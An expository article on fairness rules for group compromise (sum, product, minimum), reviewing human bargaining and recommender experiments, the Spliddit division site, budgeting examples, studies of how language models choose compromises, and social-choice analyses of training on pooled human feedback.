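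The players took turns making proposals, and after each rejection there was an 85 per cent chance that the talks would continue. The experimenters revealed neither player's prize until the end, to prevent the players from agreeing to share the money afterwards. With two red balls, 46 of 64 bargains (72 per cent) ended in agreement on bag C, compared with 66 per cent with one red ball. The second red ball therefore did not reduce agreement on C, even though it meant that C no longer had the largest product. One player objected to the red balls but accepted after the other replied that "reds are a fair price to pay for equality".

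The result changed when the experimenters gave the first proposer more power. They lowered the chance that talks would continue after a rejection from 85 to 15 per cent, which made refusing an offer very risky. With two red balls in bag C, agreements on it fell to 34 per cent of bargains, and agreements on the first proposer's favourite rose from 3 to 36 per cent. The bags were the same, and people's views about which was fairest are unlikely to have changed so much. We therefore can't treat agreements simply as judgments of fairness.

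### The product as a model of agreement

Two of Nash's conditions hold up fairly well. When real money is at stake, people seldom settle on a deal if another would leave both better off, and in symmetric situations they usually split equally. Evidence for the independence condition is mixed. The condition that units don't matter clearly fails whenever people can compare what they are getting.

That failure is serious because the proof that only the product meets Nash's conditions relies on rescaling each person's gains. If people care how many dollars or chips each of them gets, rescaling changes the problem they are trying to solve. Without the units condition, rules other than the product can meet Nash's remaining conditions. In the hen experiment, for instance, a rule of equal gains over the fallback meets them all.

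A model that predicts what two people will agree to should therefore start from equal earnings, then allow for unequal fallbacks and for large gains that equality would waste. Such a model would also explain why Moore and colleagues' participants preferred 51 for every group to 101, 101 and 1. They may well have been imagining what the groups would accept, as the contractualist reading suggests, even if the product doesn't describe that well. But this explanation has limits, because participants preferred the product to leximin in the Random set. Perhaps onlookers give more weight to the total than a bargainer who stands to lose from inequality does.

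All of these experiments had two bargainers, but the health department's problems had three groups. With three parties, two can make a deal at the expense of the third. The product rule excludes such deals because it is based on the assumption that nothing happens unless everyone agrees, which gives even the smallest group a veto. Councils and health departments usually don't give any group a veto.

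## How people rate the output of systems that decide for groups

A group recommender system collects ratings from several people and picks one film, restaurant or playlist for all of them. Unlike bargainers, the group members don't have to agree to the result. The designer has to choose a rule for combining the ratings in advance, so researchers have asked people which results seem good for a group.

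Averaging the ratings ranks options in the same order as the sum rule. Researchers in this field call the minimum rule "least misery". "Average without misery" is a kind of floor rule that removes any option someone rates below a threshold, then averages the ratings of the rest. Multiplying the ratings resembles the product rule, except that zero is just below the worst possible rating instead of at a fallback point.

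Early systems combined their users' preferences in different ways. MusicFX, which picked music for a company gym, used a version of average without misery. PolyLens, which recommended films, used least misery because its designers assumed that a small group is only as happy as its unhappiest member.

### Television for three viewers

Masthoff (2004), in *Group modeling*, compared these rules using one table of ratings. Three viewers rate ten video clips from 1 (really hate) to 10 (really like):

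| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 630 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 648 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 23 | 432 | 6 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 384 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 378 | 6 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 210 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 180 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 48 | 2 |

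All four rules fill the first five places with clips E, F, H, J and D, but they differ on the sixth. Averaging adds A, which Adam hates, multiplying adds I, and least misery adds G. Average without misery adds B if the threshold is 4. Any inequality-aversion parameter (α) between about 0.27 and 1.4 also leads to I.

In the first experiment, 39 computing students chose clips for the group, first as if there were time for one clip, then for two, and so on up to seven. Seven students followed the average exactly. Five followed least misery exactly, and another six followed it until the last choice. Five followed average without misery, and two of them used such a low threshold that their lists also fitted multiplication. But Masthoff found no multiplications on anyone's paper, whereas students who followed the average had often written out their additions. This supports Moore and colleagues'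 view that people who choose the option with the highest product don't do so by multiplying.

Ten students ranked one clip above another that was at least as good for every viewer and better for at least one. Eight of them chose G before D, although Adam and Mary prefer D and John likes the two equally. Two students said they had looked at how far apart the ratings were. Like the Bonn students who threw goods away, they seem to have preferred an even result to a better one.

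The second experiment reversed the task. Twenty-two university staff imagined that John's ratings were their own and that the other two viewers were friends. Each read three lists and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how satisfied each viewer would be. They saw the viewers' ratings but not the rules that produced the lists. Only the list produced by multiplication received at least 4 from every participant for every viewer, and its average score was above 5 for each viewer. Masthoff considered multiplication the most promising rule, though some others also did reasonably well, and suggested dropping least misery from further tests.

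This is only weak evidence in favor of the product. The lists from the four rules had five clips in common, so the comparison mostly tested whether clip I was a better sixth clip than A, B or G. Only seven or eight people judged each list. Their estimates also varied for reasons unrelated to the rules. They thought Mary would be significantly less satisfied with the list containing G than with the one containing B, although she had rated both clips 5.

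The judges' own place in the group may also have affected their ratings. Almost all of them mentioned whether a list included people's favourites, and item I is one of John's three favourites, while B and G are not. Asking about each viewer separately helps to distinguish a good result for the group from a good result for oneself. Having some judges take Adam's place would have been better still, since he dislikes item I.

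The judges also seemed to treat the step from 9 to 10 as larger than the step from 6 to 7, whereas Greene and Baron's participants were less sensitive to differences at the high end. Masthoff's best-fitting scale turns a 10 into 25 points, a 9 into 16 and a 1 into minus 25. Adding those points would move A from sixth place to fourth. Multiplying them would make no sense, because the negative scores of two viewers who hated a clip would produce a positive number. A designer therefore has to know what the ratings mean before asking whether people add or multiply them.

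### Restaurants for a group of friends

Later studies asked about fairness directly, and their judges were outsiders. Barile, Najafian and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, showed 399 people the ratings that four friends had given three restaurants, along with one recommendation. Some participants also read a short or detailed explanation of the rule behind it. They then said how far they agreed that the recommendation was fair to everyone, that the friends would agree on it and that they would be satisfied. These were the ratings, out of 5:

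| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 64 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Least misery recommends A. Averaging, majority voting and approval voting, which counts the ratings above 3, all recommend B. "Most pleasure", which uses the highest single rating, recommends C. The study didn't include multiplication, but the table can still be used to test α. A and B have the same product, so people with an α above 1 should prefer A, and those with an α below 1 should prefer B.

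Participants rated C worst on all three questions. They rated A as fairer than B when B came from majority or approval voting, which points to an α above 1. But A's advantage over B was not significant when B came from averaging, even though the restaurant was the same. Participants also did not expect the friends to be significantly more satisfied with A than with B, or significantly more likely to agree on it. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the ratings ran from 0 to 4, A's product would be 9 and B's would be 0, so someone who multiplied would also choose A.

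An earlier study used the same table and found that least misery did worse than averaging and majority voting. Its participants judged how well explanations of several rules supported a recommendation, while Barile and colleagues' participants each judged a single recommendation. People may therefore like a restaurant that least misery picks without liking the rule when someone explains it to them.

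The same research group then gave 288 people a harder task, with five friends and ten restaurants. The friends either had similar tastes, had different tastes, formed two camps, or agreed except for one person. The friends had already visited the rule's first three choices, so participants judged the fourth. This time, people rated least misery as less fair than a rule under which the friends take turns choosing. The best rule depended on the group's tastes. Taking turns and majority voting did well when there were two camps, and averaging did well when everyone's tastes differed. Most pleasure did well when the friends had similar tastes and badly when one person disagreed with the rest.

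Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, used those answers to train a language model to predict how people would rate a recommendation. The model then chose among the six rules separately for each group. A new sample of 284 outsiders rated the results on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the language model | 0.82 | 0.68 |
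| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Averaging | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Majority voting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With about 40 people judging each rule, the overall differences in fairness ratings were not statistically significant. The kind of group mattered much more than the rule, and it also affected which rules did well. For example, when there were two camps, people rated the model's choices as significantly fairer than the results of averaging. The model chose averaging for six of the 16 groups, taking turns for four, and each of the other rules once or twice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which language models make the recommendation themselves.

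The sum and the minimum scored almost the same here, while Moore and colleagues' participants clearly disfavored the sum. Differences in study design probably explain much of this contrast. Moore and colleagues had people choose between options in problems where the rules favored different ones. In the restaurant studies, people rated one recommendation at a time, and the rules may often have led to similar recommendations. Participants could notice a fairer restaurant only by finding it in a table of 50 ratings. None of the restaurant studies tested multiplication, so they can't show whether it would have scored better than the sum or the minimum.

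The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise finds no clear conclusion in this literature about which rule to use for a given purpose. Most of these studies ask people about choosing a dinner or something to watch for an evening, where a bad choice does little harm. According to *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021), people prefer different rules for cars, apartments and financial services than for restaurants and films. The results of these studies may therefore be a poor guide to decisions about clinics.

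### Whether explaining the rule makes the result seem fairer

Explanations made no detectable difference to how fair people found the recommendations in either of the restaurant studies that tested them. For example, people who read that a restaurant had the highest total rating didn't find the recommendation fairer than people who saw only the ratings and the result did. Explanations also had no effect on whether people expected the friends to be satisfied or to agree.

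Perhaps people already understood the rules. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested this with 271 people. Each saw six practice groups in which the recommendations came from averaging, least misery or approval voting. Some also got a written explanation, with or without a chart. They then had to predict recommendations for new groups, say which change in the ratings would alter a recommendation, and spot errors:

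| Explanation | Correct predictions | Correct changes | Errors judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

The explanations did not differ significantly overall, but the rule itself mattered more. People applied least misery more accurately than approval voting, and felt they understood averaging better than approval voting.

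People who were given no explanation did fairly well, so they can evidently work out a simple rule from a few of its results. This makes it harder to separate judgments of a rule from judgments of an outcome, because someone who sees several recommendations may start to judge the rule behind them. Multiplication would probably be harder to recognise. It is also harder to explain in a sentence, since most people would have little idea why "the highest product of ratings" is a good thing.

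Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* describes a study in which a group member, typically the person who had set up the decision, explained why the group should choose an option. Groups that received these explanations were more satisfied with the final decision. A friend can give reasons that fit the occasion, whereas the restaurant explanations only restated a formula. The people who read the restaurant explanations were also outsiders, and someone who has just lost out may care more about why the decision went that way.

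### Why a division website adopted the product

Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, applied the product rule. It launched in November 2014 and had attracted more than 90,000 users by the time Caragiannis and colleagues described it. To divide an inheritance, for example, each person spreads 1,000 points over the items according to how much they want each one.

The original method looked for a division in which nobody preferred anyone else's share. If none existed, it tried two weaker guarantees in turn. It then maximised total points within the strongest guarantee it could meet. In January 2016, a user dividing furniture with his three brothers tried the demo with three people and five items, each worth 200 points to everyone. He asked why the website had given one person three items and the others one each.

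Someone must end up with at most one item, so the best guarantee available was 200 points each. Both 3–1–1 and 2–2–1 meet it and total 1,000 points, so the old method ranked them equally, even though 2–2–1 is more even. Multiplying the points gives 24 million for 3–1–1 and 32 million for 2–2–1, which favors 2–2–1. Leximin and every rule with an α above zero would also select 2–2–1, so the complaint is a good argument against the old method but not for the product over these other rules.

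A stronger argument for the product is a guarantee called envy-freeness up to one good. One person may prefer another's share, but only because of a single item. If that item weren't there, the envy would disappear. Suppose Ann and Ben divide four things:

| Person | Piano | Painting | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 280 | 270 | 250 | 200 |
| Ben | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

Under the sum rule, Ann gets only the lamp, so she gains 200 and Ben gains 900. She would prefer Ben's share even without the piano, because the painting and the clock are worth 520 to her. Under the product rule, she gets the piano and the lamp, so she gains 480 and Ben gains 600. She still slightly prefers Ben's share, which is worth 520 to her, but she would prefer her own if his share didn't include the painting, because the clock alone is worth only 250 to her. No division of these four things is free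 of envy. The minimum rule would lead to the same division as the product rule here.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the product rule always provides this guarantee when the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items. To see why, let $a$ be the value of Ann's share to her and $b$ the value of Ben's share to her. Moving an item worth $x$ to Ann from Ben's share to hers multiplies her gain by $1+x/a$. At least one item that she values makes up no larger a fraction of Ben's share in his eyes than in hers, so losing it costs him at most a fraction $x/b$ of his gain. Moving that item therefore multiplies the product by at least

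$$\left(1+\frac{x}{a}\right)\left(1-\frac{x}{b}\right),$$

which is greater than 1 whenever $b-x>a$. That is exactly the case in which Ann would still envy Ben if the item weren't there. A division that leaves her in that position can't have the largest product. In the example, moving the piano to Ann multiplies her gain by 2.4 and Ben's by two thirds, so the product rises by 60 per cent.

They also tried the rule on 1,281 problems that people had entered on Spliddit. In more than 95 per cent of them, everyone got at least as much as they could have secured by dividing the items into shares and taking the one left after everyone else had chosen. Spliddit switched to the product rule in May 2016.

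The website explains guarantees like these to its users because the algorithm would be much harder to explain. Users therefore see a result and a promise about it, but not the rule. Their opinion of the result is only weak evidence about the rule, since it may also reflect how they feel about their own share. Showing the same divisions to outsiders, with and without the promise, would help separate these influences. The brother's question about the demo is closer to an outsider's judgment, because he had nothing to gain from the imaginary items, but it is one person's reaction.

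### Equal shares of a public budget

Caragiannis and colleagues point out that when goods are divisible, maximizing the product of people's gains gives the same result as a market in which everyone starts with an equal budget and buys what they like best, at prices that sell everything. Some proportional voting methods for public budgets similarly give each resident an equal share of the money and fund a project if its supporters can pay for it together.

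Suppose a town of 100 residents pays for extra opening hours at its pool and its library. Fifty people care only about the pool, 30 only about the library, and 20 are happy with either. If a resident's gain is the money that goes to places they use, the product rule gives the pool 62.5 per cent of the budget. The result would be the same if each resident controlled one per cent of the budget and the 20 flexible residents split their share 50 to 30 between the pool and the library. The sum rule would give the pool everything, and the minimum rule would give each place half.

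The connection is looser when projects can't be divided. Suppose a town has $100,000 and three projects that cost $40,000 each, so it can afford two. Sixty residents live in the north and want the two northern projects, and 40 live in the south and want the southern one. If each resident controls $1,000 of the budget, the north can pay for one of its projects and the south can pay for its own. The product rule and the minimum rule also fund one project in each area, while the sum rule funds both northern ones. So if residents called the mixed budget fairer, that would be evidence against the sum rule, but it wouldn't show which of the other rules they favoured.

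If only five residents live in the south, they have $5,000 between them and can't pay for their project, so the proportional method funds both northern projects. If gains are measured from the present situation, the product rule still funds the southern project, because otherwise five people would gain nothing and the product would be zero. The town then spends as much on five residents as on the other 95. If every resident is instead counted as already having one local amenity, the product rule also chooses both northern projects.

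## How language models choose compromises

Developers chose the rules programmed into Spliddit and the early group recommenders, but nobody writes such a rule into a language model. Researchers therefore have to learn how a model balances several groups' interests by giving it problems and counting its answers. So far, the results vary a great deal with the model and how researchers ask the question.

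### GPT-4 and the health department

Moore and colleagues gave five models the health department problems that people had judged. Instead of charts, the prompts contained text explaining how to calculate each proposal's area, its volume, both or neither. The table shows the lowest and highest counts across these four versions:

| Model | Conflict cases: product's option, of 72 | Conflict cases: sum's option, of 72 | Agreement cases: option both rules favour, of 40 |
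|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60–67 | 0 | 16–26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59–68 | 0–1 | 17–28 |
| Claude 2.1 | 63–69 | 0–4 | 9–20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30–53 | 1–18 | 11–23 |
| davinci-002 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Guessing | 24 | 24 | 13 |

One version has only 69 answers from Claude 3 Opus in the conflict cases. Davinci-002 has the same counts in all four versions, as it would if it always answered with the same letter.

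When the option with the largest product of gains differed from the one with the largest sum, GPT-4 chose the largest product in 83 to 93 per cent of cases, more often than people did in any version, and never chose the largest sum. But if it had been multiplying, it would also have chosen correctly when the same option had both the largest product and the largest sum. It did so in only 16 to 26 of 40 such cases, significantly better than guessing only in the volume version.

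A tendency to choose even-looking options would explain both results. In the conflict cases, it leads to the option that multiplying favours. But in an agreement case, the choice can be between gains of 101, 51 and 51 and gains of 51 for everyone. Adding and multiplying both favour the first, while a model that looks for equal numbers will pick the second. The counts don't show which wrong options GPT-4 chose, so this is an inference, but one of the published answers supports it. Claude 2.1 had to compare gains of 101, 1 and 1 with gains of 1, 51 and 51. The prompt already showed that the totals were equal, and the model chose the second because it "balances the outcomes most evenly". The instructions mentioned balancing the groups' desires, which may have encouraged such answers.

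Most of the models could do the arithmetic. When Moore and colleagues asked for the proposal with the largest area or volume, every model except the weakest usually answered correctly, despite some mistakes along the way. The area version spelled out the calculation of each proposal's total, but GPT-4 still found the best option in only 18 of 40 agreement cases. It did better in the Random set, where it beat guessing in every version, perhaps because perfectly equal options are rare there.

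Moore and colleagues see the agreement cases as the main mismatch between GPT-4 and people. This holds for the two versions with the area chart or its description, where people found the shared option about three quarters of the time and GPT-4 found it 45 per cent of the time. In the other two versions, people and GPT-4 did about equally well in the agreement cases and differed more in the conflict cases. With the volume chart or its description, GPT-4 chose the product's option in 93 per cent of conflict cases, compared with 67 per cent for people. With numbers alone, the figures were 88 and 54 per cent.

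These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the newest of the five models dates from early 2024. Later studies use different problems, so they can't show whether current models would repeat GPT-4's pattern.

### When nobody names a rule

Du tested three much newer models on a simpler problem. Two users had rated five options, and the model had to recommend one option for both. Half of the rating sets were random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other half came from pairs of people who had rated the same films on the website MovieLens. In 600 problems of each kind, the sum rule and the minimum rule picked different options. The user always asked for a recommendation and sometimes also told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the ratings. The table shows how often the recommendation matched the sum rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the minimum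 rule.

| Model | Random ratings, simple request | Random ratings, told to choose a method | Film ratings, simple request | Film ratings, told to choose a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

The models don't share a default, and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't consistent across the two kinds of ratings. Film ratings tend to be close together, so the option with the larger total may often lead by only half a star, which could make it less attractive. Du doesn't test this explanation.

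The audit didn't include the product rule, but in one of the published problems the product and minimum rules select the same option. Option C had ratings of 1 and 9, and option D had ratings of 4 and 4. C has the larger sum, while D has the larger minimum and the larger product (16 against 9). Anyone with an inequality-aversion parameter (α) above 0.5 would choose D. When told to choose a method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. So some of the answers that Du counts as matching the minimum rule may match the product rule just as well.

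GPT-4 never chose the option with the highest sum in the health department problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose it for the random ratings. This difference does not show that newer models have become more utilitarian, because the requests were worded differently. The health department problems asked for the best compromise between three groups. Du's users wanted a joint recommendation for two people, which gives a model less reason to choose a balanced option.

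When Du repeated a prompt exactly, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its recommendation in 8 per cent of cases, Qwen in 10 per cent and Claude in 20 per cent. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurants or trips raised the rate to about 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and to between 14 and 18 per cent for Qwen, but made little difference for Claude. All three models picked the right option in every one of 1,500 trials in which Du told them which rule to apply, so an inability to apply the rules doesn't explain the changes.

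The models rarely pointed out that there was a choice of rule. After a simple request, they recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of the conflict cases. But when the user told them not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they did so in only one of 3,600 answers. In almost all the rest, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to decide.

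A larger comparison, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), appears to show that models favour the total gain. In it, 20 models distributed a long series of tasks among 12 smaller models of varying ability. Shi and colleagues counted each task as a benefit to its recipient and measured efficiency by successful answers per unit of cost. Most of the 20 models gave some recipients far more tasks than others, which Shi and colleagues call a utilitarian orientation.

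The results fit that description poorly. On a fairness scale where 1 means everyone receives the same number of tasks, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, and their efficiency ranged from 35 to 69. A simple strategy of picking from the recipients with the best returns so far reached an efficiency of 122. Another strategy always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest, and it scored 0.96 for fairness and 39 for efficiency. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 0.42 and 44, so it divided tasks much less equally than the second strategy but produced only slightly more. A competent utilitarian would have produced much more with that level of inequality. The setting is also closer to managing a team than to settling a conflict between groups, and most managers give more work to people who do it well.

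Pressure changed the allocations here too. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations less equal, while threats or temptations in the prompts made them more equal.

### Working out a division or picking one from a list

The health department problems and Du's ratings both came with a short list of options. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, show how much such a list can affect a model's choices. They gave each problem from Herreiner and Puppe's survey of students in Bonn to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times.

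When the models had to work out the fairest division themselves, they hardly ever made everyone's gains equal. In problem 6, a third of the students gave everyone 45 points. GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In another problem, people could use a small sum of money to even out the value of the goods. Fifty-five per cent of the students found the one division that left all three people equally well off without wasting anything. GPT-4o found it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini found it in 2 per cent, and the other models never found it.

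The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna listed the students' most popular answers and asked the models to pick the fairest. In problems 5 and 6, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal division more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Llama still chose equality in less than 2 per cent of their answers across the problems, and Gemini usually picked the largest total.

Hosseini and Khanna think the models' choices from a list are closer to human values. But in problem 5, few of the students had proposed perfect equality, because another allocation was better for all three people. When given a list, GPT-4o and Claude switched from unequal allocations to choosing equality far more often than the students had proposed it. The students hadn't chosen from a list, so a fair comparison would need people who had. Still, the result resembles GPT-4's answers about the health department, where equal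 numbers were also easy to spot.

The models probably failed to find the equal divisions rather than rejecting them. Their explanations described giving out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which seldom leads to equal gains. Many of the students had followed a similar procedure. Even when prompted to minimise inequality, GPT-4o did so in only about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other models did worse. Current models should find it much easier to search through the possible divisions of six goods, so they might now produce the equal divisions that older models recognised but seldom produced.

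The answers also changed with other details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people. When the model received one of the shares, in some cases it favoured itself and in others it gave up some of its share for someone else. The students had answered much the same way whether or not they were one of the recipients.

### Groups of agents

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment with groups of five AI agents. Each agent was a language model told to act like a college student. The agents ranked the principles, made practice choices for imaginary money, and then took turns speaking for up to ten rounds before a secret vote. They kept notes between rounds because a model has no memory of its own.

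The main experiment used three versions of Gemini 2.5. Of its 33 groups, 29 chose the highest average income with a floor, as most human groups had done. Further experiments used other models, or gave the agents their roles in different languages:

| Agents | Floor | Highest minimum | Other principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (33 groups) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Three Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
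| Three American models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups are more uniform than human ones, partly because fewer AI groups failed to agree. But all the human failures came from the Polish sessions, which ended at the first deadlock. Among groups that reached a decision, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose a floor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These counts also leave out the size of the floor, which is what human groups had differed on most.

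Nearly half of the groups using Chinese models chose the highest minimum, compared with only one of the 81 human groups that reached a decision. With only three models from each country, this may reflect a single unusual model more than anything about China. Still, a researcher who had tested only Gemini would have reported a close match with people, unlike one who had tested only the Chinese models.

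Language-model agents that bargain for separate groups can miss compromises that would help every group. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represent one group and told each copy to get the best payoff for its group. One agent requested a plan, another made a single offer, and all three voted. If any agent voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

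Two of the four plans were better than the fallback for everyone, so an agent choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. The agent making the offer proposed one in only 6 of 60 games, even though the prompt reminded it that it needed three yes votes. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. The other offers all failed, because the agent whose group would have lost always voted no. The product rule would have picked one of the two plans that helped everyone. So although these agents had the veto that Nash's theory assumes, self-interested bargaining often didn't lead them to his solution.

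In an earlier test with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed by majority vote, and all 15 left some group worse off. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models that discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three gave more utilitarian ratings than models that answered alone. Results from a single model may therefore predict poorly what a team of agents will recommend.

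### Whether models can stand in for people

Asking a model is much cheaper than running a survey, so it would be useful if models' answers could replace people's. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested this by giving models the same questions that 150 people had answered, in the same order. Each question described how four pirates had divided ten items. The participant, as one of the pirates, either said whether their share was acceptable or decided whether to swap with another pirate.

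The models matched the individual person's answer 55 to 67 per cent of the time. No model could have matched every answer, because people disagreed with one another, but the models also missed the majority's answer in 18 to 40 per cent of cases. More capable models did no better, and Phi-4, a small model, came closest to people on both measures, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra. The models agreed with people most often for very small and very large shares, where people agreed with one another and researchers would have learned the least from a survey.

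Most models were also much stricter than people. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted 80 per cent of the shares that met one of three formal standards of fairness, and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33 per cent. When they could see everyone's share, people accepted 86 per cent and the model 19 per cent. The models took more than 80 per cent of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, though many people did.

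These questions were about the participant's own share, so the results might be different for outsiders judging a compromise between other people, which Han and colleagues suggest testing next. Their more general objection would still apply, because a model that nearly always follows one strict standard can't represent people who disagree. The researchers tried to fix this by training two models on the human answers, but one mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swaps.

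Token experiments show the same uniformity. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four models divided budgets at varying exchange rates, much as the Berkeley students did. Their average scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 on the index where 1 means perfectly consistent choices, while averages in comparable human studies range from 0.86 to 0.97. High consistency makes it easier to estimate a model's α, but the estimate describes only that model and prompt. Running the same model 100 times doesn't produce the range of views found among 100 people.

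A match with published results can also mislead. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study is famous, so a model may have learned from its training data that people prefer a floor. If so, replicating the result is only weak evidence that the model can predict people's answers to a new problem.

Most real decisions also come without a table of gains. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. When the rankings didn't settle the question, all four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still nearly always answered. They favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held only one item and the other held 20, and seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues also found that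 when a model appeared to be aiming for a particular standard, the outcome it chose often failed to meet it. A model's stated reason for a compromise therefore isn't enough to show which rule its choices follow.

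## Choosing a rule for AI systems that serve many people

A language model usually answers one person at a time, so it rarely has to compromise between users, but its developers do because they train a single model on ratings from many people who disagree. Other AI systems may have to settle conflicts directly, for example when they set priorities for donated kidneys or surplus food, or mediate between people who have to share one result. In all these cases the designer weighs one person's gain against another's, even if nobody sees it as a choice.

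Some disagreements don't need a compromise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes how a model can instead present the range of views that people hold, adopt the perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. These methods don't help when people disagree about a decision that can have only one outcome, such as which patient should receive the only available kidney.

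### What standard training does with disagreement

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores, while keeping it close to the original model.

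All the ratings go into one pool, so the reward model has to turn conflicting answers into a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, these scores rank responses by how often a random rater would prefer each one to a random alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Many developers first replace the raters' answers about each pair with the majority's answer. The ranking then depends on how many alternatives each response beats by majority vote.

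Moore and colleagues place most existing ways of combining values in AI, including votes, in the same family as the sum rule. But a vote doesn't reflect how much each person stands to gain. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with an example by Pearce, in which four children get either 1,001 toys each while a fifth dies of an illness, or 1,000 toys each while the fifth is cured. If the four reliably choose the extra toy, 80 per cent of the answers favour letting the fifth child die. On any sensible measure of the children's gains, the sum, the product and the minimum would all favour the cure.

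The answers still carry some information about how much people care if those with weak preferences answer inconsistently. If the four children cared so little about one toy that they answered at random, the cure would get about 60 per cent of the answers. But even the strongest preference can't count for more than one vote.

The result also depends on which alternatives the raters see. Suppose 55 per cent of them prefer response A to response B, so A scores higher. Then a clumsy paraphrase of B is added, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with the paraphrase. B's average is 72.5 per cent, so it now comes first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular concern for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer.

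### Proposals to use the product or the minimum

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on the theory of collective choice when people's feedback conflicts. Several research groups have designed training methods that keep different people's ratings separate and then apply a rule the designer chooses.

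Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which pooling people's answers hides a compromise. Half of a population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled answers split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model can't distinguish B, the compromise, from A and C. If the designer learns each half's values separately and multiplies them, B scores ¼ and the others score 0. The minimum rule also picks B. Under the sum rule all three responses tie at 1, so in this example learning the groups' values separately helps only if the designer wants something other than the largest sum.

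Zhong and colleagues' method first estimates how much each party values different responses, using what the parties have in common to reduce the number of comparisons needed. It then scores each policy by the lowest product of values that is plausible given the data, which guards against policies that look good only because of a lucky estimate. They prove that, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough, the chosen policy approaches the best one as the data grow. The method also works with the sum or the minimum in place of the product. It assumes that people report their preferences honestly, but later work that they cite shows that people can sometimes gain by misreporting them.

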